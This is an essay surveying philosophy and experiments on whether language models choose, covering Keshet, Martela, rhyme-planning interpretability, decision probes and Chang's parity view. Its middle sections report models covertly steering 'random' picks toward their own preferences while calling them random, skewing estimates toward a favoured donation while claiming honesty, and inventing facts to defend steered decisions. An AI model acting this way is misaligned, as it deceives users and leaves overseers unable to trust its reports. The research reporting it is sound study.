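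Intentionality, or being about something, is intrinsic if the content means something to the system itself. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Self-attributed action means taking an action as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise can tell whether she has kept it, and can later stand by the promise or disown it.

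Keshet argues that models lack both because of how they work. Training teaches a model to predict the next token in human writing, which rewards it for capturing statistical patterns in language, not for grasping what is true. A model trained only on text knows words through their relations to other words and has no contact with the things they name. Keshet thinks models that also process images or sound still rely mostly on text. Keshet also argues that a model has no unified point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. Drawing a token at random makes the output indeterminate, in this view, but doesn't make the model its author.

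Keshet extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some methods have a model generate several candidate answers and return the most frequent or most consistent one. Keshet argues that this only resembles weighing alternatives, because the model does not recognise the candidates as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion.

### Which premises carry the weight

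Keshet is right about randomness, but the argument barely depends on that point. It would still exclude a model that always takes the most probable word and so makes no random draws. Writers more sympathetic to machine free will, such as List, also think randomness is irrelevant. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, deliberately set the temperature to zero before arguing that language models show a form of free will.

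The premise about free will is not needed either. If responsibility requires commitment, commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, and models have none, the conclusion already follows. The argument therefore depends mostly on intrinsic intentionality, for which Keshet offers no test. Keshet leaves open whether it is a physical process, which seems sensible but means that a description of softmax and token statistics cannot settle alone whether models have it. Neurons firing can also be described without mentioning meaning, yet people's thoughts mean something to them.

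Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is also out of date. It is true of learning to predict text, but developers now also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model's past answers then affect its future ones, and the training rewards right answers instead of probable ones. This doesn't show that the answers mean anything to the model, so Keshet's premise could still be true, but it would need other support.

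A larger gap lies between the title and the conclusion. A three-year-old who prefers bananas to apples and takes the banana has made a choice by most people's standards, yet nobody holds the child morally responsible for it. Showing that models cannot be responsible would therefore not show that they cannot choose, unless choosing required everything that responsibility does. Keshet says that sampling is not choice, but the numbered argument does not reach that conclusion.

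Keshet answers four objections. The first appeals to Dennett's test for agency, and Keshet replies that predicting a system by attributing beliefs to it doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. Another comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system's states meaning or make its outputs its own. This reply doesn't seem to address the view of many functionalists, who also care about causal roles inside the system.

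The third objection comes from compatibilists, who think free will is possible in a deterministic system that responds to reasons. Porter, who takes this view, gave models moral dilemmas and then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter counts a model's adjusted judgements as evidence that it responds to reasons. This evidence is weak, because a program that merely continued stories plausibly would also change its answer when the story changed. Keshet accepts the compatibilists' standard but says models fail it because they do not evaluate reasons.

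Finally, Keshet doesn't accept the moral arguments that models write as evidence of choice, because a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but someone can confront them with what they said last week. A model that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't be held to what it said in them, although an agent with a memory might be.

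### Martela on agents built from language models

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, so that they can set themselves goals, break these into plans and change tactics in response to what happens. The two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both meet List's three conditions and so have functional free will. As ZME Science explains, this notion does not address whether anyone is "truly free".

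According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks we need to assume that such agents have free will to understand and predict them. Suppose Voyager needs iron and has no tool that can mine it. An observer who knows this can predict that Voyager will try to make one, whereas a list of token probabilities would be almost useless for this. This is a better case than the chess ending with five pieces, because nobody could write out a rule covering everything Voyager might do.

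The imaginary drone adds little evidence, since its inventor decides how it behaves. With Voyager, the explanation in terms of goals also applies to the whole agent, including the memory and code around the model. It doesn't follow that the language model alone chooses, let alone that it chooses each word.

Keshet would reply that the explanation is useful but doesn't show what Voyager's goals mean to Voyager. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use the term "free will" differently. Keshet defines it as the agency that responsibility requires, while Martela treats it as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, so an agent could have free will in Martela's sense but not in Keshet's. They disagree more clearly about who will be responsible in the future. Martela thinks responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves, while Keshet holds that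 it stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

### Rhymes prepared before the line

Keshet's claim that nothing inside a model evaluates alternatives is easier to test than the claim about meaning. Rhyming couplets are a useful test because the rhyme comes last but the rest of the line has to lead up to it. Anthropic researchers expected their model Claude to write each line word by word, without much forethought. In 2025 they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

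The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, components that each tend to stand for something recognisable. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote of a "powerful habit" instead and dropped the comparison with a starving animal. They could also inject a word that didn't rhyme. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", the model normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly selected poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

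So the model had represented two possible endings before the random draws for individual words, and changing the strength of those representations changed the whole line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, have since looked for the same thing in 23 models that anyone can download. They measured the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes, and added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced any rhyme. To check the words leading up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word.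 It produced the new rhyme about as readily as it had produced the original rhyme for unaltered lines, so the earlier words must have been leading to the new rhyme.

In most of these models, however, the intervention worked on the last word of the first line and not at the line break, so it might only have changed which word the model treated as the one to rhyme with. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that larger models carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activity there with activity from a couplet with another rhyme redirected only Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, hardly changed and still relied on the last word of the first line, which shows that a model can carry information about a future word without using it.

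This is why *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 isn't planning, even though its output is predictable. The paper counts something as a plan only if it causes both the later word and earlier words that prepare for it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model writes "an" because features for "accountant" are already active. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. With couplets, even large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead. As with Leela's chess network, how much a model looks ahead seems to vary with the model and the task.

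### Decisions that exist before the reasoning

A reasoning model may settle on an answer before it writes the steps that look like deliberation. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the model's decision from its internal activity. They often report the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

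*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes to predict five models' answers to yes-or-no questions from their internal activity just before they began to reason. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model when the question was whether a statement contained an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. When the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the other answer, the model often switched to that answer and invented support for it. One model justified a false answer by asserting that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Random pushes also changed some answers, though less often, and neither kind of push had much effect on a model trained specifically for reasoning.

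*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two reasoning models decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. Steering the models along the direction that separated the two decisions reversed 11–79% of decisions at the strongest setting, whereas steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. This suggests that the probe was not just detecting that no available tool fit the request, which is a fact about the question and not yet a decision.

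One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the model's only tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified how the same model justified such reversals on one of the tests. In 53 of the 58 cases where they agreed, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes.

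Models don't always decide before they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares decisions about whether to intervene made with and without prior reasoning. With reasoning, the probe predicted the decision little better than a guess from the text alone until near the end of the reasoning, when its AUC rose to 0.976. Without reasoning, the decision was readable immediately.

| Work | Decision | When the probe read it | AUC |
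|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Does the statement contain an anachronism? | Before reasoning | 0.988–1.000 |
| Cox and colleagues | Does the conclusion follow? | Before reasoning | 0.69–0.88 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool? | Before reasoning | Above 0.90 |
| *Why2Speak* | Intervene? | After reasoning | 0.976 |
| *Why2Speak* | Intervene? | Same prompt, reasoning switched off | 0.997 |

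Difficulty probably explains much of the variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. When the questions mainly required recalling facts, probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. Stopping the model once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. The models reconsidered or backtracked almost only in answers where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably, so the reconsidering was at least partly genuine.

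Researchers using a probe can also mistake a model's next word for its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a model puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activity just before it first named a wrong one. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be named. Confusing the next word with a decision is less of a worry when probes are applied before the reasoning begins, because the answer is still many words away. Predicting that a model will be right also doesn't show that it has already chosen an answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, could predict after a few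 tokens whether a model would eventually be right, but a student can sense that they will be able to answer a question before they have an answer.

### Weighing without a settled commitment

These results make it hard to maintain that a language model weighs nothing and selects by lottery. In the carrot poem, two endings were active together, and weakening one let the other shape the line. On the hard science questions, the answer developed as the model worked. An answer that can be read early is weaker evidence of weighing, since the model may have recalled it. Keshet could still say that the endings in the poem are competing statistical associations and that the model doesn't recognise them as reasons. The experiments can't refute this, because they show which internal states change the output, but not whether those states mean anything to the model.

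If a language model settles its answer before it starts writing, the random draws that pick each word may affect only the wording. If the answer forms during the reasoning, a draw that happens to raise an objection early could change the outcome. That need not rule out a choice, since luck also partly determines which consideration occurs to a person first.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, says that a small model has committed to an answer when no later layer of the network reverses it, even if the answer is wrong. A falling stone is committed to hitting the ground in the same sense. By contrast, a person who stands behind an answer will usually abandon it when it turns out to be wrong, and will admit to having given it.

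In the job advice example, a model asked for a second attempt at temperature 1 may recommend declining, with reasons as fluent as those it gave for accepting. A human adviser who did this would not have settled the question. Turning the temperature down would make the advice consistent but wouldn't change the model's scores, so repeating an answer isn't enough for commitment either.

Suppose the user accepts the job and it goes badly. A human adviser could explain the mistake, apologise, pay compensation or lose clients. A company could arrange some of this for an AI agent by giving it a record of its advice and a fund for paying claims. That would make the agent answerable roughly as Bergstra's roles make people answerable, through arrangements that others set up. It would not satisfy Keshet, who requires the agent to regard the advice as its own, or Smith, who wants the agent to care whether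 the advice was right.

People usually find out whether someone stands behind a decision by asking for reasons and seeing how the person responds when those reasons fail. This method is less reliable with language models. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed a model into setting the volume, the model defended the decision as if it had reached it by reasoning. A model's readiness to defend an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is its own.

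## Experiments in which models choose freely or pick at random

A shopper who wants tomato soup and finds a shelf of identical cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one. In 1977 Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser called taking one anyway "picking". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes a definition of choosing in which an act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences". The shopper isn't choosing in this sense, because the shopper doesn't prefer any can to another.

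Buridan's ass shows why a chooser also has to be able to pick. The ass stands halfway between two equally good piles of hay. If it could act only on a reason to prefer one pile, it would starve, even though it has an excellent reason to eat. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons run out falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. A shopper facing equally good cans, for example, might take the nearest one. Tossing a coin is a little different, because she would be following a procedure she had adopted to break the tie.

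Programs rarely get stuck between equally good options, because programmers have to specify what happens in a tie. McCarthy's formula for greedy John has him take action 2 unless he prefers the result of action 1, so if both would leave him with $1 million, he takes action 2 by default.

Picking and choosing can look the same in a single case. Researchers can test for the difference over many cases, because only a chooser's selections follow its preferences.

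### Asking a model to pick at random

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, listed 100 things that friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from hikes and museums to coyote hunting, political rallies and a strip club crawl. They had language models score each activity 20 times, from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). In separate conversations, a user explained that some friends couldn't agree on which of two activities to do, and asked the model to pick one completely at random, ignoring any preferences. The researchers used 10,000 such pairings.

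The model may well prefer one activity, and the user is asking it to act as if it didn't, so the case is not quite the same as picking one of several identical cans from a soup shelf. The random draws that produce a model's words do little to make its pick random, because its own scores weight them.

The experiment mainly tests whether models have stable preferences, meaning preferences that show up in one conversation and influence what happens in another. Betley and colleagues measured this by the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model selected it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. They gave the models tools in some conversations. These are the results for GPT-5.5.

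| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correlation between score and selection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 |
| A clock accurate to a millionth of a second | 0.53 |
| A fair coin flip | 0.14 |

A model could use the clock to pick at random by deciding that an even last digit means the first activity, and only then looking at the time. But GPT-5.5 often looked first and made up the rule afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did too. Claude had given climbing Mount Baldy a score of 73 and bottle service at a nightclub 20.5. In one conversation it read the clock, applied a rule about even numbers and announced the mountain. In another, the same rule would have led to the nightclub, so it used a different rule and announced the mountain again. A coin makes this harder because heads conventionally means the first option.

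Only two of the models Betley and colleagues compared, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, showed no bias, and only at their maximum reasoning setting. Both were strongly biased at lower settings, where they often wrote no reasoning.

The models may have been looking after the friends' welfare. Betley and colleagues tested this by having the models also score how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually predicted the selections better, and some controversial activities with a high welfare score but a low preference score were rarely selected. But the two sets of scores were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out the welfare explanation. That explanation matters more for whether the models were being selfish than for whether they were choosing. A model that steers people away from a nightclub for their own good has still evaluated the options, and that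 evaluation has determined the outcome.

### Whether the models admitted it

One answer can't show whether a model steered it, since a fair coin would also pick Mount Baldy half the time, but the share of steered picks can be estimated from many answers. Suppose a model selects its preferred activity in 75 of 100 pairs. Fifty steered picks and 50 fair ones would produce this result, because half of the fair ones would also land on the preferred activity. Betley and colleagues treated admissions of bias as favorably to the model as possible, by assuming that each one came with a steered pick. If 10 of the 75 answers included an admission, at least 40 steered picks did not.

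Even on this assumption, the models rarely admitted steering in their reasoning. They usually called the pick random, or warned that a language model can't be perfectly random and said they would do their best. The researchers could mostly read only summaries of these models' reasoning. The models' answers to the user were even less candid. In some cases, the reasoning showed a model deliberately picking its favourite, but the answer presented the pick as random.

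The same researchers found something similar when they asked for estimates, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side a donation to a bad one. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was 40 million or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest figure. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Gemini and some Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

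Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons for the denials. A model may intend to be unbiased but be unable to detect that it is failing, or training may have penalized admissions of bias and so taught models to leave them out. The first explanation is plausible for the giraffes but less so for the activities, where a model's reasoning sometimes flatly contradicted its answer.

### Naming the reason for a choice

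Whereas the models in *Value Leakage* were supposed to have no reason for their choices, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose for a reason and then name it. A typical problem described two drugs by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Neither drug was better on every attribute. The model had to say which drug would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and which attribute mattered most. Other problems were about public policies and software.

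The researchers tested whether a model's choices follow stable priorities and whether the model can report those priorities accurately. To find the priorities, they fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems per theme. The formula gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the difference between the options on that attribute, and adds up the results. The table illustrates this with invented weights.

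| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Durability | high | low | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Safety | low | medium | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | medium | high | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing drug A if we leave out a constant that the real formula includes. The probability of choosing drug A is then 1/(1 + e^−1.3), or 0.79. Efficacy contributes most, so it counts as the main factor. If the model chose drug A and named safety as the main factor, its report would be wrong by this standard.

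Freedman and Toni then used the formulas to predict choices on 100 new problems per theme. Across four models, each with and without reasoning, the predictions were right 80.4% of the time. A formula that gave every attribute the same weight did noticeably worse, so the models seem to have given some attributes more weight than others. The attribute that the model named matched the one that drove the formula's prediction in only 61.0% of cases.

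That gap overstates how badly the models reported their reasons. When the formula predicts the wrong drug, its driver is an attribute that favours the drug the model rejected, and a model is unlikely to give that as its reason. So the reports probably could not have matched the driver much more than 80% of the time, and 61% is about three-quarters of that. Close calls also count as errors. In the invented example, a model that named durability would be marked wrong, although durability contributed nearly as much as efficacy. When Freedman and Toni looked only at attributes favouring the option the model had chosen, the report differed from the driver in 42% of the closest quarter of cases and 11% of the clearest quarter.

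Still, some reports seem to have been wrong. The researchers took 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. Some of these changes would presumably have happened anyway, since the models didn't always repeat a choice when nothing had changed. The comparison suggests that the formula, which uses only the model's earlier choices, is often a better guide to what mattered than the model's own answer.

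However, the models weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, the models named border thickness in about 0.2% of cases. They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning patterns of behaviour that are stable enough to predict but that the model can only partly report.

### People misreport their reasons too

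In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers selected the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and said it was better made or felt nicer. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had not chosen. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

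The shoppers described themselves as choosing, but they were picking, because they had no reason to prefer any of the stockings. The models in *Value Leakage* made the opposite mistake and described their selections as picking when their preferences had influenced them. Neither group gives us much reason to trust what a chooser reports about its own selections.

People also tend to remember an option more favourably once they have chosen it. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes earlier work that found the same bias in language models, which invented details in favour of the options they had chosen and judged neutral features too positively.

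So an inaccurate report can't show that a model didn't choose, unless it also shows that the people in these experiments didn't choose. But people and models did different tasks, so the experiments don't show which of them reports more accurately. And a person who can't explain one selection may have many other ways to show what they care about, such as years of spending money on it.

### Telling a model that the choice was its own

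Psychologists have found that when people write an essay against their own views, their views often shift towards the position they argued for. The shift is larger if they believe they chose to write the essay, and in some experiments it happens only then. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance. A woman who opposes a policy but has freely argued for it feels an uncomfortable conflict, which she reduces by deciding that the policy isn't so bad. If her boss ordered her to write the essay, the order explains why she wrote it, so she has no such conflict to reduce.

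Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*, using essays about Vladimir Putin. In the first study, of 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays for Putin, 50 against him and 50 about an unrelated topic, the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings moved strongly toward the side it had argued.

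The second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether the idea of having chosen affected GPT-4o. In half of the conversations, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could freely choose between a positive and a negative essay, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Such experiments with people work the same way. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

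| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it supposedly had a choice, so mentioning a choice made the gap about a third larger. The extra shift was clear for the positive essays and weaker for the negative ones. On the numerical ratings alone, without GPT-4o's written descriptions, the difference for negative essays fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers' explanation is that the choice wording made all the ratings slightly more positive. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect.

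The researchers describe the effects as enormous by the standards of research on people. That comparison is a bit misleading, because they measured the effects against the spread of the answers, and 150 conversations with one model probably vary less than the opinions of 150 people. In rating points, the difference for Putin's overall leadership was 1.5, according to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025).

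About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was following orders, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may arise simply because a language model continues the text in front of it, so a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. They argue that this can't explain why offering a choice made the gap larger, and conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

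Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that a model only ever responds to the text in front of it, including the words "freely choose". Small changes of wording often affect models in ways that nobody would attribute to a self. They also repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. The ratings still shifted, which is good evidence that writing the essay isn't necessary for the shift. They did not repeat the second study, so their experiment doesn't explain the effect of the supposed choice. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data against the critique and add that they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient.

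Other experiments suggest that models can be more reluctant to abandon an earlier answer when they take it to be their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer. When the researchers said that the answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, and the models changed their minds 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

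The attitude shift may not be universal. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to play the participants in three classic experiments on attitude change. Some of these participants were given instructions for making decisions based on psychological theories, including cognitive dissonance. A minimal version showed no attitude change in any of the experiments. The tasks differed from the Putin essays, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the model's instructions and the setting.

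### How much imitation would explain

Language models learn from human writing, so all of these results might just be imitation. This possibility matters more for some of the hypotheses than for others.

Imitation could easily explain where the stable preferences came from. People who write about weekends in Los Angeles probably recommend hikes more warmly than coyote hunts, and medical writers care a lot about efficacy and safety. But a model's preferences can determine its selections whatever their origin, just as a teenager who learned to love hiking from her parents still chooses the hike. Imitation alone doesn't explain very well why some models are so much more biased than others. That probably has more to do with how companies train them after they have learned to predict text.

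When asked for its reasons, a model could name whatever reason a typical person would give, and it would be right whenever its own priorities were typical. This is a strong alternative to the idea that models report their reasons by looking inward. Freedman and Toni's results fit this explanation about as well as partial self-knowledge. Researchers can test between the two by training a model to have a strange priority that nothing in human writing would suggest, then asking the model what matters most to it.

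Imitation is the strongest objection to the conclusion about selfhood. In human writing, people who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him more than people whose employer ordered them to. A model that has learned this pattern would rate Putin higher after "freely choosing" to praise him than after being told to, without needing a sense of self. A general tendency to continue in the same tone would not predict this difference.

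However, some psychologists think people do something similar. According to self-perception theory, a rival to cognitive dissonance theory, people partly infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they infer other people's. If that is right, GPT-4o may resemble the human volunteers more than its critics allow. But neither result would be evidence of a free choice, because the experimenters steered both the volunteers and GPT-4o towards the essay they wanted.

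## Hard choices: when no option ranks first

In the free-choice experiments, a model could prefer one weekend activity to another or, if it had no preference, pick one the way a shopper picks among identical cans. Ruth Chang, a legal philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks many of the decisions people care about most fit neither description.

Suppose a graduate has offers from an orchestra and a law firm. Music would bring him more artistic satisfaction, and law more money and security. He knows both kinds of work well, but after months of thought he still can't say that either career is better overall. He doesn't think they are equally good either, because tossing a coin would seem the wrong way to decide. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls options like these "on a par". People can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each option is better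 in some respects, and the two are similar in overall value.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that such cases exist relies on a slight improvement to one option. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares a musician's job with an accountant's and then raises the accountant's pay by $500 a year. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps of Chang's version. Applied to the graduate, they are:

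1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with an extra $500 a year is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $500 is still not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music. By steps 2 and 3, the better-paid law job is a counterexample, so law and music are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore not better than music, not worse and not equally good.

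A program that gives each option a single score can't represent this result, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the program gives music and law 6 each, the raise might take law to 6.1 and put it ahead of music, which contradicts step 3. If the program gives music 6.2 to prevent this, it ranks music above the original law job, which contradicts step 1. More decimal places wouldn't help. The argument is a more exact version of Weizenbaum's idea that judgement can compare apples with oranges without first turning each into a number.

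Developers train a machine-learning system to raise or lower one number, called the objective function. If people's values don't always fit on a single scale, no such function can fully represent them, so Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices.

### Three rival explanations

Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. Perhaps one career is better and the graduate doesn't know which. The raise might then have put law ahead without his noticing. Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. A diner has tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet and cares only about how they taste to her. She may find that whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. This reply assumes that people know their own tastes well, but the case of the shoppers who praised one of four identical pairs of stockings suggests that they sometimes don't.

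The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the small-improvement test in the 1980s, but took it to show that some options are incomparable. On his account, there is no rational ranking of music against law, and the graduate may take either. Options can be comparable even without a common unit of measurement, since most people know whether they would rather watch television or fall in love. Chang objects that people often rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option in a hard choice. In a 2002 paper she also argued from a chain of small differences. A hopeless cellist's career would plainly be worse than the law job, but a series of small improvements could turn it into the career the orchestra has offered. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could make two comparable careers incomparable, and concludes that music and law must be comparable.

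That argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so it suggests a third explanation. The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. For a range of salaries, it would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false that law is the better career. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) also treats uncertainty about values in AI design as a problem of vagueness, although it draws on Chang's work.

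The accounts give different advice to a machine that must output something.

| Account | How music and law compare | What the machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the graduate doesn't know which | Look for evidence, then return its best guess |
| Incomparability | They don't | Return either |
| Vagueness | Nothing definite makes one better | Make "better" more precise, then rank them |
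| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Ask the graduate to commit himself |

Chang says that the relation between the options always permits a coin toss under the first three accounts, but never under parity. The first claim seems too permissive in cases of ignorance, since a machine that thinks law is probably better, with as much to gain as to lose, should recommend law. The second may be too strict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Wang would not say the same of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. If that is right, whether a machine may pick at random depends on the stakes as well as on how the options compare.

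### Settling the matter by commitment

Chang thinks people can do more than pick in a hard choice. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that people either commit or drift. A woman who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, although he had been on a par with Tom and Dick. She could also drift into living with Harry without committing to the relationship. Similarly, the graduate can commit to music, which gives him more reason to take the orchestra's offer than the law firm's. This new reason comes from his will, and it can settle the choice because the reasons supplied by the careers themselves did not.

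It is hard to say what the commitment rests on. If the graduate had a reason to commit to music instead of law, the careers were apparently not on a par. If he had none, the commitment looks like a pick, and only how he makes it or what he does afterwards can distinguish it from one. One way out is that he discovers something about himself instead of creating a reason. Queloz (2025) suggests this in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* for a similar choice between philosophy and consulting. But then the graduate was, after all, partly ignorant about what mattered most to him.

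Chang objects that the designers of present AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. For a graduate choosing between music and law, such a system picks music, picks law or ranks them equal, leaving no room for him to commit himself. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggested that this would do harm only in hard cases. Chang answered by describing parents who choose their child's career, spouse and place to live. These decisions need not be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

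A system that predicted the graduate's commitment would not satisfy Chang either. Cheng reports her view that unless the person actually commits, the machine's values and the person's will diverge. This is plausible, since a correct prediction that two people will marry doesn't make them married. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, a column for the New Statesman, Chang (2021) adds that nobody can infer the details of people's commitments from their behaviour. If the graduate joins the orchestra, an observer can't tell whether he preferred music all along, tossed a coin or committed himself.

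### Programs that leave options unranked

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project she leads to build simple versions of such machines. In one, a recruitment system flags a hard choice between two candidates to the hiring committee. The committee clarifies which values matter most, and its answer affects both the appointment and how the algorithm works from then on. The team is also building a language-model app to help someone like the graduate. It would work out whether the choice is hard, go through the values at stake and ask what the user is willing to commit to.

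Wang explains why two standard methods can't identify hard choices. The first adds up the objectives with fixed weights to give each option a single score. The second, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This method keeps both music and law, but it also keeps both options in many easy choices. For example, it wouldn't discard eating a piece of cake in favour of preventing the Holocaust, because only the first option provides cake.

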